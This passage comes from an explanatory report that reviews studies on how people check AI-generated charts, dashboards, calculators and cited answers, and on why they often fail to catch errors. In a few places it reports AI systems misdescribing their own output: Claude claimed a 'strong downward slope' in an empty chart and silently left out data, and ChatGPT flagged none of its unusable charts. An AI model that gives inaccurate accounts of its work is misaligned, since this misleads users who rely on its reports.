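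In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact. Users in those conversations directed Claude more than users in the other 8,621, but scrutinised its work less:

| Behaviour | Difference when there was an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 points |
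| Identified missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for these gaps. With groups of this size, the standard error of a difference between two percentages is at most about 1.5 points, so even the smallest gap is about two standard errors. The drop in scrutiny is also odd. Across all the conversations, people who refined Claude's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as people who didn't. People refined the work more in the conversations with artifacts, so one would expect more questioning there.

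However, the published gaps combine all artifacts, which include code and plain documents as well as interactive tools, so they don't compare generated interfaces with text. People using a calculator may behave quite differently from people drafting a letter, and the combined figures wouldn't show this. The conversations also took place before March 2026, when Claude began placing charts within its replies.

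### Why the chat records can't explain the gap

Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. It also offers two other explanations. Artifacts may be more common in tasks where factual precision matters less than appearance or function, such as designing a screen. People may also check artifacts outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

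A difference in tasks could produce the whole gap. Suppose users question Claude's reasoning in 20% of conversations about facts and 5% of conversations about design, whether or not there is an artifact. If 60% of conversations without artifacts are about facts, but only 25% of those with artifacts are, then users question Claude in 14% of conversations without artifacts and about 9% of those with them, a gap of about 5 points that doesn't come from anyone being less careful.

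Scrutiny varies by task. Biswas and Lin identified the 10% of longer conversations in which users questioned the chatbot most. These made up 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5% of those that began with a writing task. The mix of tasks among Claude's artifacts would therefore tend to lower scrutiny if most were documents, but might raise it if most were code.

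Checks made outside the chat are a bigger problem for conclusions about interactive tools. A user can test a generated mortgage calculator on a loan whose payment she already knows without typing anything to Claude. Chat records therefore probably miss the most checking for the tools that are easiest to test.

All three explanations predict fewer sceptical messages in conversations with artifacts, and those messages are the only relevant evidence in the records. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to give people the same task with and without artifacts and observe what they did both in and outside the chat.

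Some professionals check outside the chat. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports how 18 people who work with data visualisation check language models' output. Eight look for visible errors, a check one of them called "the sniff test". Five check a few data points, five compare summary statistics such as the minimum and maximum with the source, and three go back to the raw data. Only three ask the same model or another one to check the work, so Anthropic's method would miss most of this group's checking.

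The most common of these checks finds only visible errors. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu and colleagues similarly found that analysts often relied on quick sanity checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that the 22 professionals in Gu's study first asked what the tool had done, and considered whether the results made sense only once something looked off. If the procedure seemed plausible, they might therefore skip the check most likely to reveal a wrong result.

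### When the chart is both claim and evidence

Many users of generated charts have never made a chart. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had never made one and gave each three tasks to do with ChatGPT, using data on either films or cars. One task was to show a film investor which genres perform better. Participants had no time limit and wrote three to five insights after each task.

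In 26 of the 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced a chart that was unusable or hard to interpret, the participant wrote down something false, or both. Of the 178 charts, 42 were unusable or hard to interpret, and ChatGPT did not flag any of them. The charts averaged almost two design flaws each. Missing units were the most common, followed by unsuitable labels and truncated axes, which can make small differences look large.

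Participants were still fairly happy with the results, rating their confidence at 3.7 and their satisfaction at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight of them linked their trust to how clear the charts seemed, and seven to how well ChatGPT followed instructions. Neither quality shows whether the numbers are right. One participant called the charts "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although they had an average of 2.4 design flaws.

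Eight participants also expressed doubts about ChatGPT, but the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data in all 60 sessions. Participants reacted more to faults they could see, trying 16 times to clear up cluttered charts. Eleven of those attempts failed. A request for one change can make the model redraw the whole chart, and one participant said that a small adjustment had "completely wrecked" it. Someone who notices a fault but can't get it fixed may use the faulty chart anyway.

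These figures don't measure overreliance. Clutter makes a chart hard to read but doesn't make it false. Participants wrote down at least 180 insights. Only 11 were false, and participants copied none of those 11 from ChatGPT. Ten of the 11 came from badly designed charts, which suggests that people misread the charts. But design flaws were so common that most mistakes would have involved a flawed chart anyway.

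The study's most important point for generated interfaces is that users need evidence from outside the chatbot to check its claims. If a chatbot says in text that film earnings have risen, a chart from an independent source can settle whether they have. But a chart the chatbot draws itself might also be wrong, even though it is the evidence a user would naturally turn to.

Two participants ran into this problem without knowing it. They asked about film budgets and earnings over time and got line charts of almost identical design with opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's films for one participant and added them up for the other. An invented example shows how this can happen:

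| | Films | Earnings per film | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 | $50 million | $500 million |
| 2010 | 40 | $30 million | $1,200 million |

A chart of films' total earnings rises steeply, while a chart of average earnings per film falls. Both calculations are correct, but an investor who wants to know what a typical film earns needs the average. If she sees only the chart of totals and checks ChatGPT's remark that earnings have grown against it, the two will agree.

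This makes checking less worthwhile. In the earlier mortgage example, a check was worth up to $20 to a user because it would catch 80% of errors. If she checks the model's claim against the model's own chart, and the chart repeats the error three times out of four, the check catches only 20% of errors and is worth up to $5. She may be sensible to skip it. For checking to be worthwhile again, she needs to compare the claim with something the model did not produce, such as the original data or a payment she already knows.

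Taking more control of the design didn't clearly help these beginners. In 37 of the sessions that Lee and colleagues compared, participants specified a design or questioned the output, and in 23 they left the decisions to ChatGPT. The charts averaged 1.6 flaws in the sessions with more control and 1.3 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Every unusable chart came from a session with more control, and in some of these sessions the participant had asked for something that couldn't work.

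The charts in these sessions were static, but the researchers also sent the 60 opening requests to Gemini and to Claude, which built interactive dashboards. Claude's charts had about one design flaw each, compared with about 2.5 for ChatGPT's first charts. But in one case Claude described a "strong downward slope" in an empty chart. It also left out data points without saying so, including film genres with few films. A user could see that the chart was empty but would have to know the data to notice a missing genre. No participants used the dashboards, so the comparison can't show how often people would catch either fault.

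### Errors that hide in a dashboard

*The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 dashboard specialists based in 14 countries, each with about 8 to 25 years of experience. Seven said that AI-generated visualisations look convincing but are difficult to verify. One professor found them beautiful but thought they did not reliably preserve the data.

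One of two errors a consultant described was in a generated mock-up. The model had written a key business figure directly into the program instead of calculating it from the data, and the figure was wrong. Such a figure is especially risky because it doesn't update when the data change, so it can become wrong after somebody has checked it.

In the other case, a chart looked correct but had its months in alphabetical order, starting with April, August and December, so any trend across it was meaningless. The axis seemed to show numbers, which hid the mistake. A written list of months in that order would have looked strange to almost anyone. In the chart, a viewer could find the mistake only by checking the data behind the axis or by knowing roughly what the year's pattern should be.

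The consultant noticed both errors, so they are examples of an expert checking successfully. They don't show how many similar errors he missed or how well a customer would have done. The interviews also include no measurements, and some of the specialists work for companies that sell dashboard software or advise clients on it.

Still, the specialists described a practical limit on checking, whatever people's attitudes. Six said that AI can generate so many candidate designs that evaluating them becomes laborious. One, who teaches visualisation, reported that her students now build more complete applications than in earlier years but struggle to explain them. A student who can't explain how her dashboard calculates a figure will find it hard to tell whether the figure is right.

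### A display meant to help people check

Showing users how the model reached its answer might solve the problem. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* with LinkQ, a program that answers questions from a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things). A language model turns the user's question into a database query. LinkQ then displays the query, a table explaining each item in it, a diagram of the links it will follow, and a live diagram showing which step the model has reached.

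The researchers designed these displays with help from specialists so that users could catch the model's mistakes. They tried LinkQ with 14 practitioners who knew something about both knowledge graphs and language models, and included some questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. They told participants that it would make mistakes, showed them an unexpected answer, and put warning icons on everything the model had generated.

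Participants often trusted LinkQ's wrong answers, and some invented reasons to believe them. When LinkQ named *Gladiator* as the best picture of 2023, one participant remembered that the film was old but wondered whether its sequel had won. When LinkQ wrongly found no security weaknesses linked to the Chrome browser, another participant thought this made sense because Chrome probably gets a lot of support.

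What people checked depended on what they understood. Participants who knew knowledge graphs well studied the query before running it, and if it looked reasonable, they tended to believe the answer, even when it was wrong. Those who knew less almost never looked at the query. Seven of the 14 followed links to the source entries, five tested an answer against related facts, and four accepted answers at face value. (Some people did more than one of these.)

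The practitioners checked much more than the chart beginners did. But they had more training, a warning, and links to follow, and the researchers repeatedly asked them how confident they were, so the difference may not come from the display.

Li and colleagues think the live diagram of the model's steps was the main cause of the misplaced trust. It was the participants' favourite feature, and one said it gave "so much insight into what's going on". But the diagram showed only that the model had searched the database and written a query, not whether it had understood the question. Nobody used LinkQ without the diagrams, so the researchers based their conclusion on what participants did and said. A controlled comparison might find that the diagrams made no difference or even helped.

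Some of the trust in LinkQ was justified. In a separate test of 120 questions, it answered about 78% correctly, compared with about 28% for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, working alone. However, the user study deliberately included some questions that LinkQ handles poorly.

People designed LinkQ's display in advance, so it isn't a generated interface. A model that builds a page for one request could include similar diagrams, and it would probably choose them less carefully. The study is a warning that users may be reassured by seeing the model's working instead of using it to look for mistakes.

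### How much checking text gets

The chart study, the interviews and the LinkQ study had no group that received the same content as text, so they can show that people seldom check generated charts, or check them badly, but not that people check them less than they check text. People don't seem to check text much either.

The records Biswas and Lin analysed are useful here because they are text conversations, the latest from October 2025. They contain 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. Of the 368,644 answers with something to check, only 1.33% included a written web address and 1.46% any kind of link or stored source.

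About 32% of the answers contained wording that invoked research, experts or reports. A small manual audit suggests that a third of these detections were mistaken, which would leave about 21%, still some 16 times the share with a web address. Such wording implies that evidence exists but gives the reader no link to check it.

Users probably saw evidence with a larger share of answers than the records show, because saved conversations can leave out sources that appeared on screen. Newer chatbots may also cite sources more often. But if these records are even roughly representative, a generated chart without sources is no harder to trace to its evidence than the text answer it replaces.

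Visible questioning made up 28.7% of replies overall, and a minority of conversations accounted for much of it. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. A product could therefore have a respectable average even if most of its users questioned very little.

Users questioned answers more when they included a web address. Compared with carrying on, they were about 1.7 times as likely to ask for support and about 1.9 times as likely to dispute the answer. A source may give people something specific to argue with, or chatbots may include addresses mainly when the subject is contentious. The records don't show which explanation is right.

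### Are people less willing to check?

There is only weak evidence that people are less willing to check generated charts and tools than text. It rests almost entirely on Anthropic's gaps of 3 to 5 points, which could be due to a different mix of tasks or to testing that Anthropic didn't see. There is much stronger evidence that people check little in either format. A generated interface could reduce this already low level of checking.

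People do seem to have doubts about AI. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by describing what they want to an AI. A third were professional developers, a third were beginners and a third had no programming background. All three groups gave similar ratings of the quality of the AI's code, and all tended to agree that it can look right and still behave wrongly.

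The groups were about equally aware of the risks, but they differed much more in how often they check the code. About 45% of the professionals said they always check it before using it, and only people with no programming background said they never do. These are self-reports, so the true rates of checking may be lower. The people who never check may know the risks but not know how to check.

Being willing to check does seem to help people who have the skill to do it. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and found that those who read the AI's code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Almost all of the developers (99.1%) said they had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. That figure doesn't show how often they relied on the AI too much, because a developer who had let through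 one bug would have given the same answer as one who had let through hundreds.

### Could they find the errors if they tried?

The best way to test whether people can check a model's work, apart from whether they are willing to, is to ask them to look for errors. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals reviewed a language model's analyses of marketing data. The researchers repeatedly told them that the AI often makes mistakes, explained its code in plain language, and asked them to identify the errors. Participants still frequently missed flaws serious enough to spoil a business decision, many of which took no technical knowledge to recognise.

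Spreadsheets are among the simplest tools a model can build, but they cause similar trouble. *TableTalk* (2025) describes a system that helps people create spreadsheets with a language model. Participants in its study used two tools, and evaluators found formula errors in the finished spreadsheets from both. Some participants struggled to correct the formulas because they didn't understand them. Fawzy and colleagues found the same difficulty with code. People with no programming background were more likely than the other groups to give up on a problem because they couldn't follow what the AI had written.

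A lack of relevant skills seriously limits people's ability to check generated work, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence that people become less willing to check. It covers several kinds of generated work, including a case where people were actively looking for mistakes. But none of these studies shows that the same people would have found the same mistakes in text, and a misleading average is as easy to miss in a sentence as in a chart. Generated tools are probably harder to check when the error is in something the page doesn't show, such as a formula, a filter or a number written into the code, and telling users to be careful will do little about such errors.

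## Do sliders and other controls help people find errors?

Someone who can't read a generated calculator's code can still change an input and see whether the result makes sense. But moving a slider might also give her an unjustified feeling of control and understanding. How much the controls help her find errors depends on the kind of error, as an invented savings calculator shows.

### What the sliders show

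A user asks how much she will have if she saves $500 a month for 30 years at 6% interest a year, compounded monthly. The calculator uses the standard formula:

Balance = d × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] ÷ r

Here d is the monthly deposit, r is the monthly interest rate (0.5%) and n is the number of months (360). The page displays about $502,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculator leaves out inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, that balance will be worth only about $207,000 in today's money.

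The user tries the sliders. Doubling the deposit doubles the balance, and a higher interest rate raises it. At 0% interest the balance is $180,000, exactly the sum of her deposits. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing, and use it when they don't know the right output but do know how it should change. The calculator passes every check. Then she moves the slider for the number of years:

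| Years of saving | Balance on the page | Value in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $82,000 | $61,000 |
| 20 | $231,000 | $128,000 |
| 30 | $502,000 | $207,000 |
| 40 | $996,000 | $305,000 |

Both columns rise, so nothing looks odd. But the sliders only let her explore the formula that the model chose, which leaves out inflation. As a result, the balance on the page is about a third too high after 10 years and more than three times what it should be after 40.

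Even if she remembers inflation, she may not be able to correct for it with these controls. A common shortcut is to subtract inflation from the interest rate. Setting the rate to 3% gives about $291,000, which would be roughly right if she raised her deposits each year with inflation, but is far too high for a fixed $500 a month.

Other mistakes would be easier to find:

| Error | Example | What moving a slider shows |
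|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | The balance falls as interest rises | The fault, at once |
| Impossible value | The program treats 30 years as 30 months | A balance of $15,000 at 0% interest, less than she paid in |
| Slightly wrong formula | Deposits and interest are added once a year, giving $474,000 | Nothing odd, unless she has a correct figure to compare |
| Missing variable | No inflation | Nothing |
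| Wrong fixed data | An out-of-date tax rate in the code | Usually nothing |

### An experiment in which interaction helped

There is good evidence that an interactive page can help people find some errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, and nine of the solutions contained an error. A language model had turned the same solutions into pages in four formats, and each student used only one format.

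| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Text in steps, with highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

The differences in time could be due to chance. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a mistake. But in separate comparisons, all three interactive formats did better than plain text on accuracy and error location.

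Only one solution in ten was right, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The first column alone therefore can't show that students became better at telling right from wrong. But they also had to identify the faulty step, and the gap between plain text and the diagram was larger on that task. Given the share of right solutions, the figures imply that students accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong ones in plain text and between 5% and 16% in the diagram, so overreliance fell too.

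This is a fairer comparison of formats than the chat records in Anthropic's study, because the content and the mistakes were the same in each format. But the students knew they were looking for errors, and their buttons only moved them through the reasoning one step at a time, without letting them change any inputs. The interactive pages also had colour coding, a summary of the problem and a layout that kept the question beside the solution, so these features may have helped rather than the buttons.

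A student could find a missing step, one of the nine kinds of error, by comparing the solution with the question, which contained everything needed to solve the problem. The savings calculator's user can't use her question to discover that the calculator leaves out inflation, because she didn't mention inflation either.

### The illusion of control

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an "illusion of control", in which people expect more success in a game of chance than the odds justify. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. 27 workers chose their ticket and 26 were handed one. When Langer offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others.

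In another experiment, Langer varied how involved people were with their lottery tickets. Some learned their ticket's three numbers over several days, while others learned them all at once. She then offered everyone a ticket in a different lottery with better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of the others. By analogy, someone who has spent ten minutes adjusting a savings plan might become attached to the result.

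Later research gives reasons to doubt that choosing makes people overestimate their odds. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, whose four attempts to reproduce Langer's and related results all failed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one, people bet an average of 18 cents on a lottery number whether they had chosen it or not. When some numbers had better odds, those who could choose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20, so the method could detect a justified change in confidence.

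In a few of the experiments, people gave slightly better odds to an option they had chosen. Klusowski and colleagues traced this to a minority who already believed some options were luckier and picked those.

Langer's office workers may have had other reasons to keep their tickets, such as liking the player on the card or fearing regret. When Bar-Hillel and Neter offered students a small payment to exchange a lottery ticket for another, fewer than half agreed, while more than 90% accepted the same offer for a pen. The results ruled out inflated odds as the explanation and suggested regret instead, since a ticket can win after its owner gives it away.

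Choosing a ticket is also unlike using a slider, which people move repeatedly while watching a number change. Clark and Wohl describe a study of a control that is slightly more like a slider. Patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Those who had a dial they believed could reduce the gas felt less anxious and had fewer panic symptoms, although the dial did nothing.

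The savings slider, by contrast, does control the number on the screen. The user would be mistaken only if she took this control as a sign that the number was right. None of these experiments tested for that mistake, so they give little support to the claim that sliders cause overreliance.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

A different illusion fits sliders better. People tend to think they understand how things work in more depth than they do, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method:

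1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items worked.
4. They answered a question about each mechanism and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

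People claimed more understanding before they wrote explanations than after. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio works. Someone using the savings calculator learns to operate it within seconds, and may then feel that she knows where the $502,000 comes from. If she had to explain in writing what that sum would buy in 30 years, she might notice that she didn't know.

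She might also become less confident in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people lower their ratings of how well they understand something even after explaining an unrelated phenomenon. A lower rating therefore doesn't show that she has found a particular gap in her knowledge, let alone an error in a tool.

### Controls that steer a model's writing

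A recent experiment measured how controls affect people's sense of control over a language model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a system that turns phrases in a request into sliders, switches and menus. If someone asks for a funny blog post, "funny" can become a slider. At each step, the system compares how likely the model is to produce each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) with and without "funny" in the request. The slider then multiplies the difference:

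Adjusted log-probability = log-probability without "funny" + λ × (change due to "funny")

The word has no effect when λ is 0, its normal effect when λ is 1, and a greatly exaggerated effect when λ is 3, the slider's maximum.

Twelve people used this system and an ordinary text chat with the same model to reproduce emails and explanations in given styles. They rated both on scales from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Text chat | Controls |
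|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 4.08 | 6.25 |
| Transparency | 3.08 | 6.17 |
| Understanding how changes to the request affect the output | 3.25 | 6.25 |

Their results improved less. With the controls, their texts met an average of 3.61 of the four style requirements, compared with 3.31 in the text chat.

Zhang and colleagues kept the facts in the target texts the same and scored only whether participants matched features such as tone, length and audience. The higher ratings therefore can't show whether people would have noticed a false statement.

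Participants had some reason to find the system transparent. Clicking on a control highlighted the words it had encouraged or discouraged. In a separate test, these highlights correctly predicted how a word's probability would change 81.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for words without highlights. One participant used the highlights to discover that two of their own instructions, to emphasise contributions and to be factually accurate, conflicted. Finding such a conflict is useful, but it doesn't show whether any sentence in the output is true.

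### Explanations that people can explore

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how people responded to wrong advice. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then could change each answer after seeing the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the advice. Other groups could also explore explanations of it, either in a dashboard or by chatting. The explanations included a what-if tool, which let people change an applicant's details and see whether the advice changed. Some people chatted by choosing from preset questions, and others typed freely to an assistant that ran on GPT-4.

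| | Final answers that agreed with the AI | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 50% |
| Chat with preset questions | 89% | 23% | 60% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 89% | 11% | 48% |

People with either kind of explanation were much more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. The improvement in the last column was statistically clear only for the chat with preset questions. Overall accuracy in these groups was between 62% and 67%, with no significant differences between them, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone.

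Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because people who were given explanations spent longer on the study. They took an average of 34 minutes with the dashboard and 62 with the GPT-4 chat, compared with 22 for people given only advice. The what-if tool has the same weakness as the savings slider. It can show that the AI would approve the applicant if she earned more, but not whether the AI is right to reject her.

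He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. They inferred this from the pattern of reliance and did not test it by asking people to explain the system and then rate their understanding again. The study also had no group that could only read the explanations, so the explanations themselves, rather than the ability to explore them, may have caused this pattern. The AI was wrong on only about three of the ten applications, so each person's score in the middle column is based on very few decisions.

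The dashboard was no worse than the chats, and people kept significantly more of their right answers with it than with the GPT-4 chat. Fluent conversation may therefore be at least as persuasive as charts and controls.

### When interaction works as a test

Moving a slider tests a tool if the user already knows what a correct tool should do and a faulty one would probably do something else. For example, a user can test a mortgage calculator by entering a loan whose payment she already knows. Seeing the payment change smoothly as she drags the slider doesn't test it, because almost any calculator will do that, whether or not its results are correct.

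Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test should reassure her. If q is the chance that the calculator was right to begin with, s is the share of faulty calculators that the test would expose, and a correct calculator always passes, then:

P(right | passes) = q ÷ [q + (1 − q) × (1 − s)]

Suppose a calculator has an 80% chance of being right. If playing with the sliders exposes 5% of faulty calculators, finding no error that way raises the chance to only 81%. If comparing the result with a known case exposes 70% of them, finding no error raises it to 93%. A user who thinks the sliders are as good a test as the comparison will therefore put the chance at 93% after playing with them, when it is only 81%.

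A known case also has to test the part of the calculation she is unsure about. An old bank statement could confirm that the savings calculator compounds interest correctly, but it wouldn't reveal that the calculator ignores inflation, because the statement isn't adjusted for inflation either. She would need to work out what the answer depends on, then look for each item in the controls, a visible formula or a list of assumptions. An inflation slider would have made the omission obvious, but a model that leaves inflation out of its formula is unlikely to add a slider for it.

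## Sources, confidence marks and provenance displays

The user of the savings calculator would be more likely to notice the missing inflation if the page listed its assumptions or linked to its sources. Designers can add marks such as links, colours on doubtful numbers, panels that list the evidence for each claim, and arguments for the conclusion. A good mark lowers acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones. In signal detection terms, it raises d′ instead of only moving the threshold, c.

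Few experiments report enough data to apply this test. Several measured only trust, and one measured how much of a draft people rewrote, regardless of whether the draft was correct.

### Sources that people can open

The best evidence is on clickable sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people in the United States eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Each question came with an answer from an invented assistant called Theta. The answers included an explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, both, or neither, and each participant saw one right and one wrong answer of each kind.

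| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without sources or explanations, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible. Adding sources reversed this. It raised d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, from −0.33 to 0.15. It barely changed c, which measures their overall tendency to accept answers and is lower when they accept more (−0.61 without sources, −0.55 with them). Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept any answer, lowering c to −0.86. Sources clearly affected right and wrong answers differently (p = 0.002), but the increase in right answers accepted could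 by itself be due to chance.

Sources also helped when there was an explanation, which is the more realistic case because chatbots nearly always give one. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9% and did not lower acceptance of right ones. Leaving out the explanation would reduce overreliance further, but based on the figures in the table, people make more correct decisions with sources alone only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate model, they make more correct decisions with both, even though they catch fewer errors.

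Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no sources, and people opened one for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still accepted its answer 63% of the time, even though the source was probably accurate. Those who had sources but didn't open them accepted the wrong answer 76% of the time, and those who had no sources did so 80.5% of the time. People chose whether to click, so the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with.

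People may click on sources even less in ordinary use. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT on a video call while thinking aloud, and checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT supplied them. That is more than twice the rate in the online experiment, where nobody was watching.

The experiment also mixed answers with and without sources, and 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources. If every answer in a product has links, users can no longer treat missing links as a warning.

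### Links that nobody opens

A link can also reassure people who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random ones taken from other people's questions.

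Trust ratings averaged 7.7 for answers without citations, 8.1 for those with one and 8.2 for those with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. They treated each person's ten ratings as independent, so both estimates are less certain than they look.

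Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them. A check meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, not reading the source, but that may have been enough to expose some of the random citations. When people checked random citations, the answers averaged 7.55, no better than answers with no citations.

A much larger experiment found that bad links did not detectably reduce trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Participants rated each answer on five scales from 1 to 7, which the researchers averaged into a trust score. Links raised the score by 0.09 points. Replacing one link with a broken or irrelevant one lowered the score by 0.02 points, a difference that could be due to chance. People spent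 the most time on the first answer they saw, but a bad link did not significantly lower their trust in that answer either.

Neither experiment counted how many wrong answers people accepted. The gains in trust were small, about 0.17 standard deviations in Ding and colleagues' experiment and 0.08 in Li and Aral's. Under the rough conversion used earlier for the effect of looks, the first gain would raise overreliance in the example of 200 answers from 40% to about 47%, and the second would raise it to about 43%.

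So a source can lower overreliance among people who open it and raise it among people who don't. A simple formula combines the two effects:

Change in overreliance = (1 − k) × u − k × s × F

Here F is the share of wrong answers that people accept when no source is linked, and k is the share of cases in which they open the source. The share of those accepted errors that people reject after opening the source is s, and u is how much an unopened link raises acceptance of wrong answers. Suppose F is 60%, s is 50% and u is 5 percentage points. If people open the source 10% of the time, overreliance rises by 1.5 points. If they open it 26% of the time, overreliance falls by about 4 points. The two effects cancel out when people open it about 14% of the time. If the source is irrelevant and opening it exposes no errors, the link can only increase overreliance.

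The value of u is the least certain part. In the Theta experiment, participants who left the sources unopened accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who had no sources, so these results don't suggest that unopened links misled them. The evidence that unopened links mislead people comes from trust ratings.

A designer can try to raise k. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation. A generated page could also print the relevant line from a source next to the figure it supports, so that the user can compare them without clicking, though none of these experiments tested this.

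### Colour on a doubtful number

A confidence mark can show people where to look for evidence, although it doesn't supply any. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first tested people without confidence marks. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, where the better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

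The AI tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and on four easy comparisons its users were as accurate as people using a search engine. In the fifth comparison, the model tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, and 47% of people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine. Nobody who received a wrong answer from the model asked it again. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

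In a second experiment, 120 people all used an AI tool, this time built on GPT-3. The tool could report the probability the model had assigned to each number it generated. One group saw plain text. A second saw numbers highlighted in red if their probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher. A third saw only the red highlights. On the comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those with both colours and 53% of those with red alone. On the two easy comparisons, the three groups were about equally accurate.

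This is a good result by the test of wrong and right answers, and the records show why. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question on the hard task, compared with 5 of 24 on the easy task before it. Without colours, 2 of 19 followed up. The red marks made people check when there was something to find, unlike the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's flight experiment, which appeared with every directive.

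However, anyone who asked the model again was likely to get the right figure, because the researchers had given it the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the hard task. A real user who repeats a question may get the same mistake. Even in the experiment, more than 40% of the people in each colour group chose the wrong car.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a right number is red. That matters more as models improve. Suppose a program marks 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

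| Error rate | Wrong answers marked, per 1,000 answers | Right answers marked, per 1,000 answers | Share of marks that are on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |

With the better model, seven out of eight marks are false alarms. People may then reject many right answers or learn to ignore the colour.

### Highlight it, hide it or make it vague

Colour did not help in longer texts. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, gave 148 employees of one company biographies of little-known people, written by ChatGPT. Each biography made about 34 factual claims, and human annotators had judged 43% of them false. After each of four biographies, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. Each participant saw one of five versions:

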